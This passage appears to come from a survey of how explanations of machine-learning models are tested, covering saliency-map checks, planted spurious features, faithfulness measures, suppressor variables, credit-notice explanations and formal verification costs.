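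Their other argument is that when only the upper layers are randomised, a method can lose points on this test because it is faithful. Such a network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and g is the randomised upper layers. If φ does not respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on that pixel whatever g does, so a faithful map should leave it blank before and after randomisation. In one of their examples, the surface of a lake stayed unimportant throughout.

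That argument does not cover a completely random network, which has no trained layers left, and guided backpropagation's maps did not change in that case either. Yona and Greenfeld's objection still applies, so the failure shows only that these maps can't distinguish a trained network from a random one on those pictures. Passing the check is even weaker evidence, since noise also passes it. A network's score on test data is already enough to reject an untrained network, so a more useful experiment needs faulty networks that score well.

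### A planted background and other known features

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network then classified 97% of empty backgrounds correctly, so it had learned to use them. The team compared the importance maps from 15 explanation methods with two reference maps. One put all the importance on the background, and the other weighted the background using the map obtained when the network was shown only the background.

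All the methods gave some importance to the background. Their SSIM with the weighted reference was between 0.78 and 0.98, while random noise scored about 0.000003 against the same kind of map. With the unweighted reference, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. One of those two was VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the picture. It had the highest score of all on the weighted reference, so the same method could score very well or very badly depending on the reference.

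The reference maps may also be wrong. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a network trained on these pictures could classify them from either the animal alone or the background alone. A faithful map might therefore include the animal.

To make sure of the right answer, Zhou's team took photographs of two bird species, gave them random labels, and altered only the pictures with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark. The birds now carried no information about the label, so a network that got over 95% of new pictures right had to be using the alteration. The measure was the share of the total attribution that fell inside the altered region *F*,

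Σ |sᵢ| over the pixels in F ÷ Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels,

where sᵢ is the score of pixel *i*. This share should be close to 100%.

The team trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration (watermarks, blur, pixel noise, and changes in brightness or hue), and 70% of them passed the 95% mark. None of the five attribution methods consistently came close to placing 100% of its attribution in the altered region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% for regions that covered 40% of the picture, compared with 40% for random scores. The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent, although its absence was the only basis for a negative answer. As networks became more accurate during training, and so depended more on the alteration, the share of attribution in the altered region rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks.

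The measure is stricter than a reviewer would be. If a watermark covers 2% of a picture and gets 30% of the attribution, its pixels in the attribution map are on average about 21 times as bright as the rest. A reviewer would probably notice it, even though 30% is far from 100%. The map is less helpful for blur and changes of colour, because highlighting part of the bird doesn't show whether the network responds to the bird or to its colour.

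Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They assigned positive and negative labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. The network got over 97% right, which it could do only by using the articles. But its attention weights, which some researchers treat as explanations, gave the articles 8.6% of the total, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

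Models that choose their own explanation first did much better. One part of such a model selects a few words, called the rationale, and another part classifies the review from those words alone. The selection was nearly perfect in all but one case. Part of the faithfulness comes from the design, because the classifier can't use words it never receives. But the guarantee is incomplete. When only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, one type of model often also selected articles from the other half, and a reader would wrongly assume that those mattered.

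### Faults that the maps missed

In the debugging study, Adebayo and colleagues also flipped 10% of the training labels. The network trained on these labels was 88% accurate on new pictures, compared with 94% for the normal network. The researchers then compared two maps of the same training picture, one from a network that had learned its correct label and one from a network that had learned the wrong one. The SSIM between the two maps was 0.73 to 0.99 for every method, so the maps were little help in finding the wrong labels. The maps could still have been faithful, because a network that has learned to call a certain dog a bird may use the same pixels as one that has learned to call it a dog.

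The team also gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. Its gradient maps looked fairly similar to those from a network trained on clothing, with an SSIM of 0.70, but the rank correlation between the scores was 0.001, so a person comparing the maps by eye would have missed how much they differed.

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tried a wider range of faults. They trained 12 normal networks that differed only in the random seed, and collected 24 faulty ones of the same design. For each picture they computed

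anomaly score = (average distance from the network's map to the 12 normal maps) ÷ (average distance between two normal maps),

with a distance measure that matches human judgements of similarity well. A method detected a fault if the network's average score over 50 ordinary photographs was higher than that of every normal network. Besides attributions, they tested caricatures, which are pictures that a program generates to exaggerate what a layer responds to in the original.

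All the methods detected the networks trained on very noisy or heavily stylised pictures, but those networks also had much lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. The table shows how many of the less obvious faults each method detected.

| Fault | Networks | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation | GradCAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden trigger changes the answer | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
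| The class number was printed on some training pictures | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One class was missing from the training data | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces were blurred in the training data | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No method did well on every fault, and the best method for one fault could be the worst for another. The networks with a missing class got every picture of that class wrong, so measuring accuracy separately for each class would have revealed the fault.

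Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the anomaly score was higher for pictures on which a faulty network misbehaves. For pictures with a hidden trigger, the attribution methods reached an AUC of at least 0.94. But across all faults and methods, 54% of the AUCs were between 0.4 and 0.6, indistinguishable from chance. The high AUCs also required pictures that contained the trigger, which a reviewer may not have. Denain and Steinhardt cite later work by Casper and colleagues, who found that most attribution methods could roughly locate a trigger but did no better than a simple baseline.

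They designed these tests to be easy. The normal networks were unusually alike, and half the networks with triggers had learned them from 30% to 50% of the training data. The failures are therefore more informative than the successes, especially since few reviewers have a dozen normal networks for comparison.

### When nobody has told the reviewer about the fault

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes the case closest to the watermark model. The researchers used hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays, and pictures of dogs. Before training a faulty network, they added a spurious feature (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to one class. They then added the feature to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many moved into the class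 trained with it. They classified a network as faulty if more than 85% moved and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

A reviewer who knows about the tag would naturally look at a map of a tagged picture. The team compared such maps with a reference map that highlighted only the tag. The table gives the average SSIM for the faulty network first and the normal network second.

| Pictures | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
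|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.65 and 0.56 | 0.66 and 0.53 | 0.67 and 0.46 | 0.81 and 0.61 |
| Knees | 0.51 and 0.42 | 0.49 and 0.48 | 0.47 and 0.41 | 0.76 and 0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71 and 0.76 | 0.76 and 0.73 | 0.79 and 0.77 | 0.88 and 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of a picture. All four methods highlighted the tag both for the faulty networks and for networks that did not use it. For the dogs, the gradient's maps matched the tag slightly better for normal networks than for faulty ones. A reviewer who rejected every network with a highlighted tag would therefore reject many good ones. The team had classified the networks by adding the tag and running them again, which separates the two kinds clearly.

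A reviewer who doesn't know about the tag may have only pictures without it. For these, the SSIM between the faulty and the normal network's maps was 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.32 to 0.42 for the three other methods. By the team's rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so most of the maps differed. But maps from two normal networks may also differ, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. This may explain why Integrated Gradients could detect all four networks with printed class numbers in Denain and Steinhardt's test but still be of little help to someone with a single network. Their test used 12 normal networks to show how much variation to expect. With the blurred background, all the attribution methods worked poorly even when the reviewer knew what to look for.

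Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but it missed the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. If the user tested only medical concepts, the faulty and normal networks looked alike. A third type of explanation ranks the training pictures by their influence on a prediction. For a faulty network, more of the top pictures contained the spurious feature, but again the user had to start from a picture that contained it.

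### What people did with the explanations

Similarity scores don't measure whether a person would judge a model correctly, so both studies included a trial with people. In the 2020 trial, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells programs for recognising dog breeds. They saw pictures, predictions and heat maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend each program for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

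| Program | Median rating with gradient maps | With SmoothGrad | With Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Learned the backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The participants rejected the program with wrong labels mainly because its predictions were wrong. They gave the same reason for rejecting a program whose top layer had random weights and one that had to classify unfamiliar breeds. Most participants said the maps for the program that relied on backgrounds did not highlight what they expected, so the maps probably lowered their trust. But they did not clearly reject this program, as their ratings varied widely and some still recommended it. The maps had the most influence in this case, which was also the only one where the team had found them informative. The team cautions that people can often judge predictions about dogs for themselves,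 and might rely more on explanations in a field they don't know.

The 2022 trial had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Adebayo and colleagues told only one of two groups about possible spurious features. They also included people who saw only predictions, which makes it possible to estimate what the explanations added.

| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Faulty network, not told | Normal network, told | Faulty network, told |
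|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The figures are median ratings on the same scale of 1 to 5. Without explanations, people rated the faulty network at least as highly as the normal one. Among people who knew nothing about the fault, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the faulty network's rating by a point, which suggests some suspicion, but no group clearly rejected it. Among people who had been warned, only those who saw TCAV explanations clearly rejected it. People who saw influential training pictures gave both networks a median rating of 3, whether or not they had been warned, so the medians give no sign that these explanations helped them tell the two apart.

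### Newer tests and verified explanations

Two studies from 2026 come close to these experiments. Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on disguised models, and Chapagai and colleagues compared heat maps across hospitals. Neither study repeats the earlier trials, so they don't show whether people would now do better at rejecting a faulty network.

None of the experiments from 2018 to 2022 included a verified explanation. Hadad's and Wu's teams produced proofs for networks without planted faults, so their results can't be compared with these. But sufficient explanations do have one advantage over heat maps by definition. Suppose pasting a tag onto an empty corner of a clean X-ray changes a network's answer. If a sufficient explanation of the clean X-ray covers every possible value of the pixels outside it, it must include at least one pixel where the tag would go. Otherwise, pasting the tag would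 change the answer without changing any pixel in the explanation, which the proof rules out. No theorem requires a heat map to highlight any part of that corner.

A reviewer could still overlook the tag in the corner of the X-ray. If many other changes to the image also alter the model's answer, the explanation would contain pixels from all over the X-ray, and the corner would not stand out. The explanation may also leave the corner out altogether if the proof covers only changes too faint to draw a tag.

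## What a faithful explanation does and does not show about performance

When Adebayo's team tested explanations on the network that relied on backgrounds, one method ranked first or near last depending on the reference map. Most measures of faithfulness don't use a reference map, but they also give conflicting results, because researchers differ on what a faithful explanation has to get right. Even an explanation that everyone accepts as faithful does not by itself show whether the model performs.

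### Three measures that rank explanations differently

Shanklin and colleagues compare three measures from earlier work. Here, s(x) is the model's confidence in the output it gave for the input *x*, and φⱼ is the score an attribution gives feature *j*. A rationale, *R*, is a set of important features without scores, often the few that an attribution ranks highest.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures how badly the scores predict what happens when the input changes. For random changes *I*, where Iⱼ is the amount subtracted from feature *j*,

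infidelity = E[ (Σ φⱼIⱼ − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² ].

Lower values are better. DeYoung and colleagues added two measures for rationales in 2020:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept),

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed).

A good rationale has low sufficiency, because its features support the output almost as well as the whole input does, and high comprehensiveness, because removing those features takes away the output's support.

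These can conflict even for a model with four features. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, the model's confidence, on a scale up to 20, depends on which features are present:

| Features present | Confidence |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| All except 1 | 8 |
| All except 2 | 17 |
| All except 3 | 18 |
| All except 4 | 19 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |

We compare three attributions of the output for the full input. Each one's rationale is its two highest-scoring features, and we average infidelity over removing one feature at a time.

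| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution scores best on each measure. Attribution A has a perfect infidelity score because its scores are exactly the losses from removing each feature alone. But the model's confidence is only 1 when features 1 and 2 are kept without the others, so A has the worst sufficiency. The measures disagree because they use different altered inputs and different criteria for judging the results.

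### Choosing a measure for a purpose

Shanklin and colleagues describe a measure of faithfulness by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the assessments. Infidelity averages the squared gap between the predicted and actual change in confidence over random changes to the input. Comprehensiveness uses a single altered input, with the rationale removed, and measures the drop in confidence. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing measures in this form, and each rewritten version ranks explanations in exactly the same order as the original.

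They conclude that the eight measures share one idea of faithfulness, that a claim about the model's behaviour should be true. The idea is incomplete because an explanation rarely comes with a definite claim. A reader can take the rationale "income and savings" to mean that the decision needed these features, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they were enough for it, which sufficiency tests.

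The measures agree partly because the framework admits only those that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. Someone who thinks an explanation must match the model's internal steps, as researchers who study circuits do, has a different idea of faithfulness rather than a version of this one.

If the general idea leaves these choices open, we have to justify them by how the explanation is used. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notice that American creditors must send when they refuse credit. In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select the reasons given in the notice. Their procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant and uses the Shapley value to divide the difference in their log-odds of default (the logarithm of the odds that the borrower won't repay) among factors such as credit history. The notice then names the factors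 with the largest shares.

The purpose of the notice helps determine the right reference applicant. The bank's researchers illustrated the procedure with a strong applicant, at a favourable 75th percentile on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues prefer someone who only just qualifies, because the notice must explain why the creditor refused the application instead of approving it. An example in the regulation's official interpretation also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score.

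Knowing the purpose of an explanation does not settle how to treat factors that interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments independently add 3, and recent credit applications independently add 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 to each factor in the interacting pair, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting the figure for credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4. If the applicant had missed approval by 3.5, that correction would have been enough, while correcting either named factor alone would not. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

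Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't work in general either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so this rule would name neither. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. Their framework shows an auditor which choices need to be justified, but auditors who disagree about the notice's purpose can still reach different verdicts on the same explanation.

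### Consistency and sufficiency over many inputs

The measures so far consider one input at a time. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, instead ask whether an explanation that accompanies one prediction holds for other inputs. Write e(x) for the explanation of *x*, and draw another input, x′, from the distribution that the model faces. Then

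consistency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) ),

sufficiency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) is also true of x′ ).

This sufficiency is a different quantity from DeYoung's, and higher is better. Suppose a model classifies landscapes, and 100 pictures contain a zebra. For 60 of them, the explanation is "contains a zebra" and the output is "savannah". For the other 40, the explanation is "contains a fence" and the output is "farmland". The zebra explanation has a consistency of 1, because every picture that receives it gets the same output. Its sufficiency is only 0.6, because the model outputs "savannah" for only 60 of the 100 pictures that contain a zebra.

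SHAP has perfect consistency because its scores add up to the output minus a fixed average, so two inputs with identical scores must have identical outputs. This is compatible with the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns telling different models apart, because consistency only compares inputs to one model.

To estimate either quantity, Dasgupta and colleagues draw *n* inputs. For each one, they find the other sampled inputs that share its explanation (or of which the explanation is true) and compute the share with the same output. If there are none, the input counts as 0. The average over all *n* inputs is the estimate, and its mean squared error is at most

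4/n + ( Σ p(π) exp(−(n − 1) q(π)) )².

The sum runs over all possible explanations π, where p(π) is the share of inputs that receive π and q(π) the share of which it is true. For consistency the two are equal. With 64 equally common explanations and 500 samples, the bound is 0.008, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.09. With 2,048 equally common explanations, the same sample gives a bound of about 0.62, which is useless. To bring the mean squared error below ε however common each explanation is, it is enough to have

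n ≥ (number of possible explanations) × (12/ε) × ln(3/ε).

Dasgupta and colleagues checked this on decision trees that served as their own explanations, so both true values were 1. The estimate was accurate with very few samples for a tree with 64 leaves, but it took 4,300 samples to reach even 0.9 for a tree with 2,048 leaves.

An explanation that never recurs can't be checked this way. Dasgupta and colleagues tried an explainer that highlights every word on a classifier of film reviews. Its true consistency and sufficiency are 1, but both estimates were 0 because no two reviews were the same. Highlighting the word with the largest weight in the model gave estimates of 0.69 and 0.71, and always highlighting the first word gave 0.37 and 0.48. They also prove that some pairs of explainers, one with a true value of 1 and the other with 0.5, give identical explanations on every finite sample.

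Both quantities depend on the inputs the model receives. The team divided census records into two populations with different shares of high earners. Anchors, which gives rule-based explanations, had the highest consistency in one population (0.934), and SHAP had the highest in the other (0.885). So a hospital can't assume that a method that was faithful on another hospital's patients will be equally faithful on its own.

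### From a faithful explanation to a verdict

Suppose we explain each of the watermark model's outputs by whether the film has the mark. Films with the same explanation always get the same output, so consistency and sufficiency are both 1, the highest possible scores. The scores are the same at hospital B, even though no film there has the mark and the model does no better than chance.

To get from an explanation to a verdict on the model, a reviewer needs three premises:

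1. The explanation is faithful, so the model gives its outputs for the reasons named.
2. The explanation covers the inputs that matter, so the model will give its outputs for the same reasons in use.
3. There is a standard for which reasons are acceptable, and these reasons meet it or fail it.

The standard for judging the watermark model comes from knowing that a scanner's mark has nothing to do with disease and that hospital B doesn't use it. If hospital B began to stamp its films as hospital A does, the model and its faithful explanation would stay the same, but a reviewer who cared only about accuracy at the two hospitals would now pass the model. The reviewer's decision depends on whether hospital B stamps its films, and no explanation of the model contains that fact.

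A model may also have to meet standards other than accuracy. American law forbids a lender to refuse credit because of an applicant's race, even if race helps to predict default. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the required notices were meant partly to discourage discrimination, since creditors who have to state their reasons are less likely to discriminate. This purpose would be defeated if an unfaithful notice gave a harmless reason instead. A faithful notice would reveal the discrimination, but the grounds for rejecting the model would come only from the law.

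A faithful explanation supports a weaker inference about performance when the model's reasons are good. If it shows that a model responds to fluid in the lungs, a doctor will approve of the reason, but the model's cut-off may be too low or too high. For the network that Chapagai and colleagues tested, an explanation that named the right feature could have been true both at the training hospital and at Stanford, where the cut-off no longer worked. The model may also have other reasons for the same output, as in the rule that gave one patient two sufficient explanations. An accuracy bound doesn't require a standard of acceptable reasons, because it is based directly on the number of right answers.

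### Faithful weight on a feature that carries no information

The best possible model can give weight to features that have nothing to do with the answer. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses such a case. Reviewers often expect a good model to give these features no weight, and by that standard they would reject the best model here.

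A version with X-rays shows how. Let *z* be 1 if the patient has pneumonia and −1 if not, and let *d* be the amount by which the scanner's exposure brightens or darkens the whole film. The model receives the brightness of the lungs, x₁, and of an empty corner, x₂:

x₁ = z + d, x₂ = d.

The exposure has nothing to do with disease, so a model given only the corner could do no better than chance. But the difference x₁ − x₂ equals *z*, so a model that computes it is always right. For example, suppose a patient with pneumonia has a film that is too dark, with *d* = −3. The lungs have a brightness of −2, which by itself suggests a healthy patient. Subtracting the corner's brightness gives −2 − (−3) = 1, the correct answer.

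The corner is a suppressor variable, a feature that carries no information about the answer but helps the model remove noise from a feature that does. The model's weights are 1 and −1, so a faithful attribution gives the corner as much importance as the lungs. A reviewer who knows that disease never shows in the corner might reject a perfect model for a reason that would justify rejecting the watermark model.

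The correction doesn't have to be perfect for the weight to be large. In the more general model of Wilming and colleagues, the noise in x₁ and x₂ has standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and correlation *c*, and the best ratio of weights is

w₂/w₁ = −c × s₁/s₂.

With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the best model gives x₂ slightly more weight than x₁. Its accuracy is 96.9%, compared with 86.8% for the best model that uses x₁ alone.

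Tests of faithfulness don't help here, because they correctly confirm that the model uses the corner. Setting x₂ to 0 in the X-ray example leaves an output of *z* + *d*, so the model starts to make mistakes. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) lists the gradient, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LRP and counterfactual explanations among the methods that give suppressors importance. It proposes that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the right answer, and concludes that popular methods are unreliable for quality control because they break this rule.

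That criticism is misplaced because the methods don't measure whether a feature predicts the disease. Attributions of 1 and −1 accurately describe this model. The error comes from treating a feature's weight as evidence that the feature predicts the disease. But Haufe and colleagues are right that no explanation of the model alone can prevent this error. If the two features were unrelated, the same weights would mean that the model combines two separate pieces of evidence, and only the data can show whether the features are related.

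They also question whether such a model "uses" the suppressor at all. If the hospital retakes the film at a different exposure, the lungs and the corner change in brightness by the same amount and the output stays the same, but if someone brightens only the corner, the output changes. Whether the corner affects the diagnosis therefore depends on which altered films one compares. This is the first of the choices that Shanklin and colleagues ask auditors to justify.

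The problem also arises outside images. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model may give weight to age to correct for this. In hiring, a model may give weight to a protected attribute because the attribute predicts performance at work, or because the model is removing the attribute's influence from another feature. Suppose a test gives one group five points too many at every level of skill. A model that subtracts those points uses group membership, and its output is fairer as a result. This model would fail a standard that forbids any use of the attribute, but without the correction it would fail a standard that requires equal scores for equal skill. A faithful explanation is needed to apply either standard, but it doesn't show which one to use.

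Measuring how each feature varies with the model's output across the data can distinguish the cases. Haufe and colleagues describe a method of this kind, called Pattern, which relates each feature separately to the output of a linear model. In the X-ray example, x₁ has a covariance of 1 with the output if half the patients are ill, and x₂ has a covariance of 0. For the watermark model, the covariance between the mark and the output would be positive. The method distinguishes the two corners because its scores depend on the data as well as the model. However, a score of 0 does not mean that the model ignores the corner, since brightening the corner alone would still change the diagnosis.

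Weight on a suppressor is harmless only while the suppressor tracks the noise. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with variance 1, and at hospital B the brightness of the corner varies just as much but is unrelated to the brightness of the lungs. Subtracting the corner's brightness then adds noise, so the model is right 76% of the time, compared with 84% for a model that ignores the corner. The explanation is equally true at both hospitals, even though the weight on the corner makes the model perfect at hospital A and less accurate at hospital B.

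### Faithful explanations that disclose little

An explanation may also be true but cover too few inputs to show whether the model performs well, and some companies have a reason to prefer such explanations. For example, a competitor who collects enough of a lender's decisions and explanations can train a copy of the lender's model. To guard against this, *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) introduces FaithfulDefense, a method that gives completely faithful explanations while revealing as little of the model as possible.

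FaithfulDefense works on models that consist of rules, where the lender refuses anyone who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. An explanation is faithful if it includes every condition of a rule the applicant was refused under, and it may add other conditions that are true of the applicant. If the rule is "income below 5,000", then "income below 5,000 and age at most 20" is a faithful explanation for a 19-year-old refused under that rule. FaithfulDefense searches for the extra conditions that make the explanation apply to the fewest people in the training data, within a limit on the explanation's length.

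Anyone who fits such an explanation also fits the rule, so the lender must refuse them too. Zhong and colleagues confirmed this on three credit datasets by using explanations to predict refusals. The false positive rate is the share of people the model approved for whom the explanations wrongly predicted a refusal.

| Explanations | FICO credit data | German credit data | Loan approval data |
|---|---|---|---|
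| LIME | 19.78% | 15.71% | 3.33% |
| The matching rule itself | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FaithfulDefense | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the definition and would hold for any data. LIME has no such guarantee, and its explanations were wrong about nearly one in five approved applicants in the FICO data.

The team then let simulated attackers make 2,000 queries and train a copy of the model. On the FICO and German data, the copies were usually less accurate when attackers received FaithfulDefense explanations than when they received the matching rules. The difference was less clear on the loan approval data. In some cases, attackers who received FaithfulDefense explanations did about as badly as those who received none. Against one type of attack, however, FaithfulDefense sometimes protected the model slightly less well than LIME after the first 1,000 queries, because attackers could use its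 faithful explanations directly as predictions.

Competitors and auditors both want to know how the model treats other applicants, so an explanation that withholds this from competitors also withholds it from auditors. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with an income below 5,000 and anyone from a certain district. A 19-year-old from that district with a low income receives the explanation "income below 5,000 and age at most 20". If 10 of the lender's 1,000 applicants fit that description, the auditor has learned for certain what the model does with 1% of them. The explanation doesn't mention the district rule, which may be the illegal one. Zhong and colleagues say that a faithful explanation needs to give only one reason, and that the lender should tell applicants there may be others.

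The extra condition can also mislead the applicant. A 20-year-old might conclude that the lender would approve the same application a year later, but the income rule applies at any age. Zhong and colleagues reply that the lender could have split its rule in two, one for people up to 20 and one for people over 20, without changing any decision, and the explanation would then be an actual rule of the model. This is true, but the definition is weak because it accepts conditions that are enough for a refusal without being minimal in the sense of Marques-Silva and Ignatiev. The refusal would stand if age were dropped. The official interpretation of the American credit regulation also requires the stated reasons to relate only to factors that the creditor scored, so a notice that mentions age might not comply if none of the lender's original rules uses it.

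An auditor can try to learn more about the model by collecting many explanations, but FaithfulDefense repeats an earlier explanation whenever one fits a new applicant, so later explanations often reveal nothing new. A regulator with access to the full set of rules would find the district rule by reading them once.

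## Whether guarantees can reach large models

A regulator can read a short list of credit rules from start to finish, but not the weights of a neural network. Guarantees about networks therefore depend on programs that analyze the weights, and the computation these programs need can grow much faster than the network.

### Why each proof costs so much

Most verifiers handle networks whose units compute max(0, *z*), where *z* is a weighted sum. Such a unit is on when it outputs *z* and off when it outputs 0. If every unit's state were fixed, the network would reduce to one linear formula that is easy to check. But across a range of inputs, many units can be either on or off, and *k* such units have up to 2ᵏ combinations of states. That is about a million for 20 units and more than 10³⁰ for 100.

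Verifying a network of this kind is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. A particular large network may still be easy to check.

Modern verifiers avoid most of the combinations by branch and bound. They first compute a rough bound for the whole range of inputs. If the bound is too loose to settle the query, they pick an undecided unit, treat "on" and "off" as separate cases, and bound each one again. Suppose a network computes

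y = max(0, x) − x + 0.5

for *x* between −1 and 1, and the verifier has to prove that *y* is positive. If it tracks only the smallest and largest value of each part, the lowest possible output is 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, which proves nothing. If the unit is on, however, *y* is x − x + 0.5 = 0.5, and if it is off, *y* is 0.5 − x, which is more than 0.5 because *x* is negative. One split was enough here, but every further split can double the number of cases.

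Finding a minimal sufficient explanation takes much longer than answering a single query, because the deletion algorithm makes one query per feature. A handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 pixels, so with a limit of 60 seconds per query, the algorithm could take up to 13 hours for one digit. A chest film of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels would need over a million queries, or 12 days at one second each.

### What a time limit does to an explanation

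The definition of a minimal explanation assumes that the verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) gives an example in which the verifier sometimes runs out of time. A small network classifies breast tumours from nine measurements, each of which can change by up to 0.6. The verifier proves that the first five can all vary, finds a counterexample for the sixth, and runs out of time on the seventh. The usual algorithm then fixes the seventh, proves that the eighth can vary, and runs out of time on the ninth. The resulting explanation is {6, 7, 9}, although only the sixth is known to be needed.

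On larger networks, the usual algorithm returned explanations that averaged 248 to 731 features, and it had not found a counterexample for any feature it kept. The explanations were sufficient, but nobody could tell how many of their features were necessary.

De Palma and colleagues propose letting an unresolved feature vary in all later queries. The verifier then searches a larger range of inputs, where counterexamples are easier to find. In the tumour example, the verifier finds one for the eighth measurement and one for the ninth. The new explanation is {6, 7, 8, 9}, with the seventh marked as unknown and the other three as counterfactual. This explanation is still sufficient, because the verifier has proved that the class stays the same when only the first five vary.

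The team regards the counterfactual features as more important than the unknown ones, but readers should be careful with this label. The earlier run had proved that the eighth measurement could vary together with the first five, and it led to a counterexample only when the seventh was also free to vary. The labels also depend on the order of the queries. For one network and a set of colour photographs, one order gave an average of 210 counterfactual features and another gave 262, although the explanations were almost the same size.

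The table shows the explanations the team computed with its fastest algorithm, FaVeX. The team used the usual definition for the first two networks and the new one for the others. The radius is the largest permitted change to a feature, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | Units | Pictures and radius | Average features in the explanation | Average time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 10 | 20 | Digits, 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
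| Two layers of 10 | 20 | Traffic signs, 0.05 | 352 | 26 seconds |
| Two layers of 50 | 100 | Digits, 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| Two layers of 50 | 100 | Photographs, 0.008 | 204 | 14 seconds |
| Three-layer convolutional | About 25,000 | Digits, 0.25 | 255 (160 counterfactual) | 10 minutes |
| Three-layer convolutional | About 25,000 | Photographs, 0.03 | 462 (210 counterfactual) | 19 minutes |
| Seven-layer convolutional | About 230,000 | Digits, 0.25 | 457 (207 counterfactual) | 74 minutes |
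| Seven-layer convolutional | About 230,000 | Photographs, 0.06 | 733 (467 counterfactual) | 109 minutes |

The photographs are from CIFAR-10. The figures for the seven-layer network are rough because they come from only three pictures per dataset. Under the usual definition, the same network took about four hours per digit and seven hours per photograph.

FaVeX is faster than earlier algorithms partly because it tests features in groups and switches to single features when the groups stop helping. It also starts each search for a counterexample from the most promising input of the previous search. On the small networks, this made it up to 16 times as fast as the best earlier method. On the largest network and the photographs, it took 6,533 seconds, only about 5% less than the 6,869 seconds needed to test one feature at a time. FaVeX also reuses the case splits from one query in the next,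 which helped on small networks but not on large ones.

These times are also favourable because both convolutional networks had been trained to be easy to verify. An explanation that contains 457 of a digit's 784 pixels is hard to learn anything from, even if the guarantee holds.

### Freeing many features at once: FAME

A verifier can't test features separately and then free all those that pass, because two features may each be harmless alone but change the answer together. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, avoid the long series of queries by giving each feature a price. From one pass through the network, they compute a bound for every wrong class *i*:

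(score of class i) − (score of the right class) ≤ bᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ, summed over the features j that can vary.

Here cᵢⱼ is the most that feature *j* can contribute to class *i*'s advantage. If the right side is at most zero for every wrong class, all these features can vary at once. Each wrong class therefore has a budget of −bᵢ, and the aim is to free as many features as the budgets allow.

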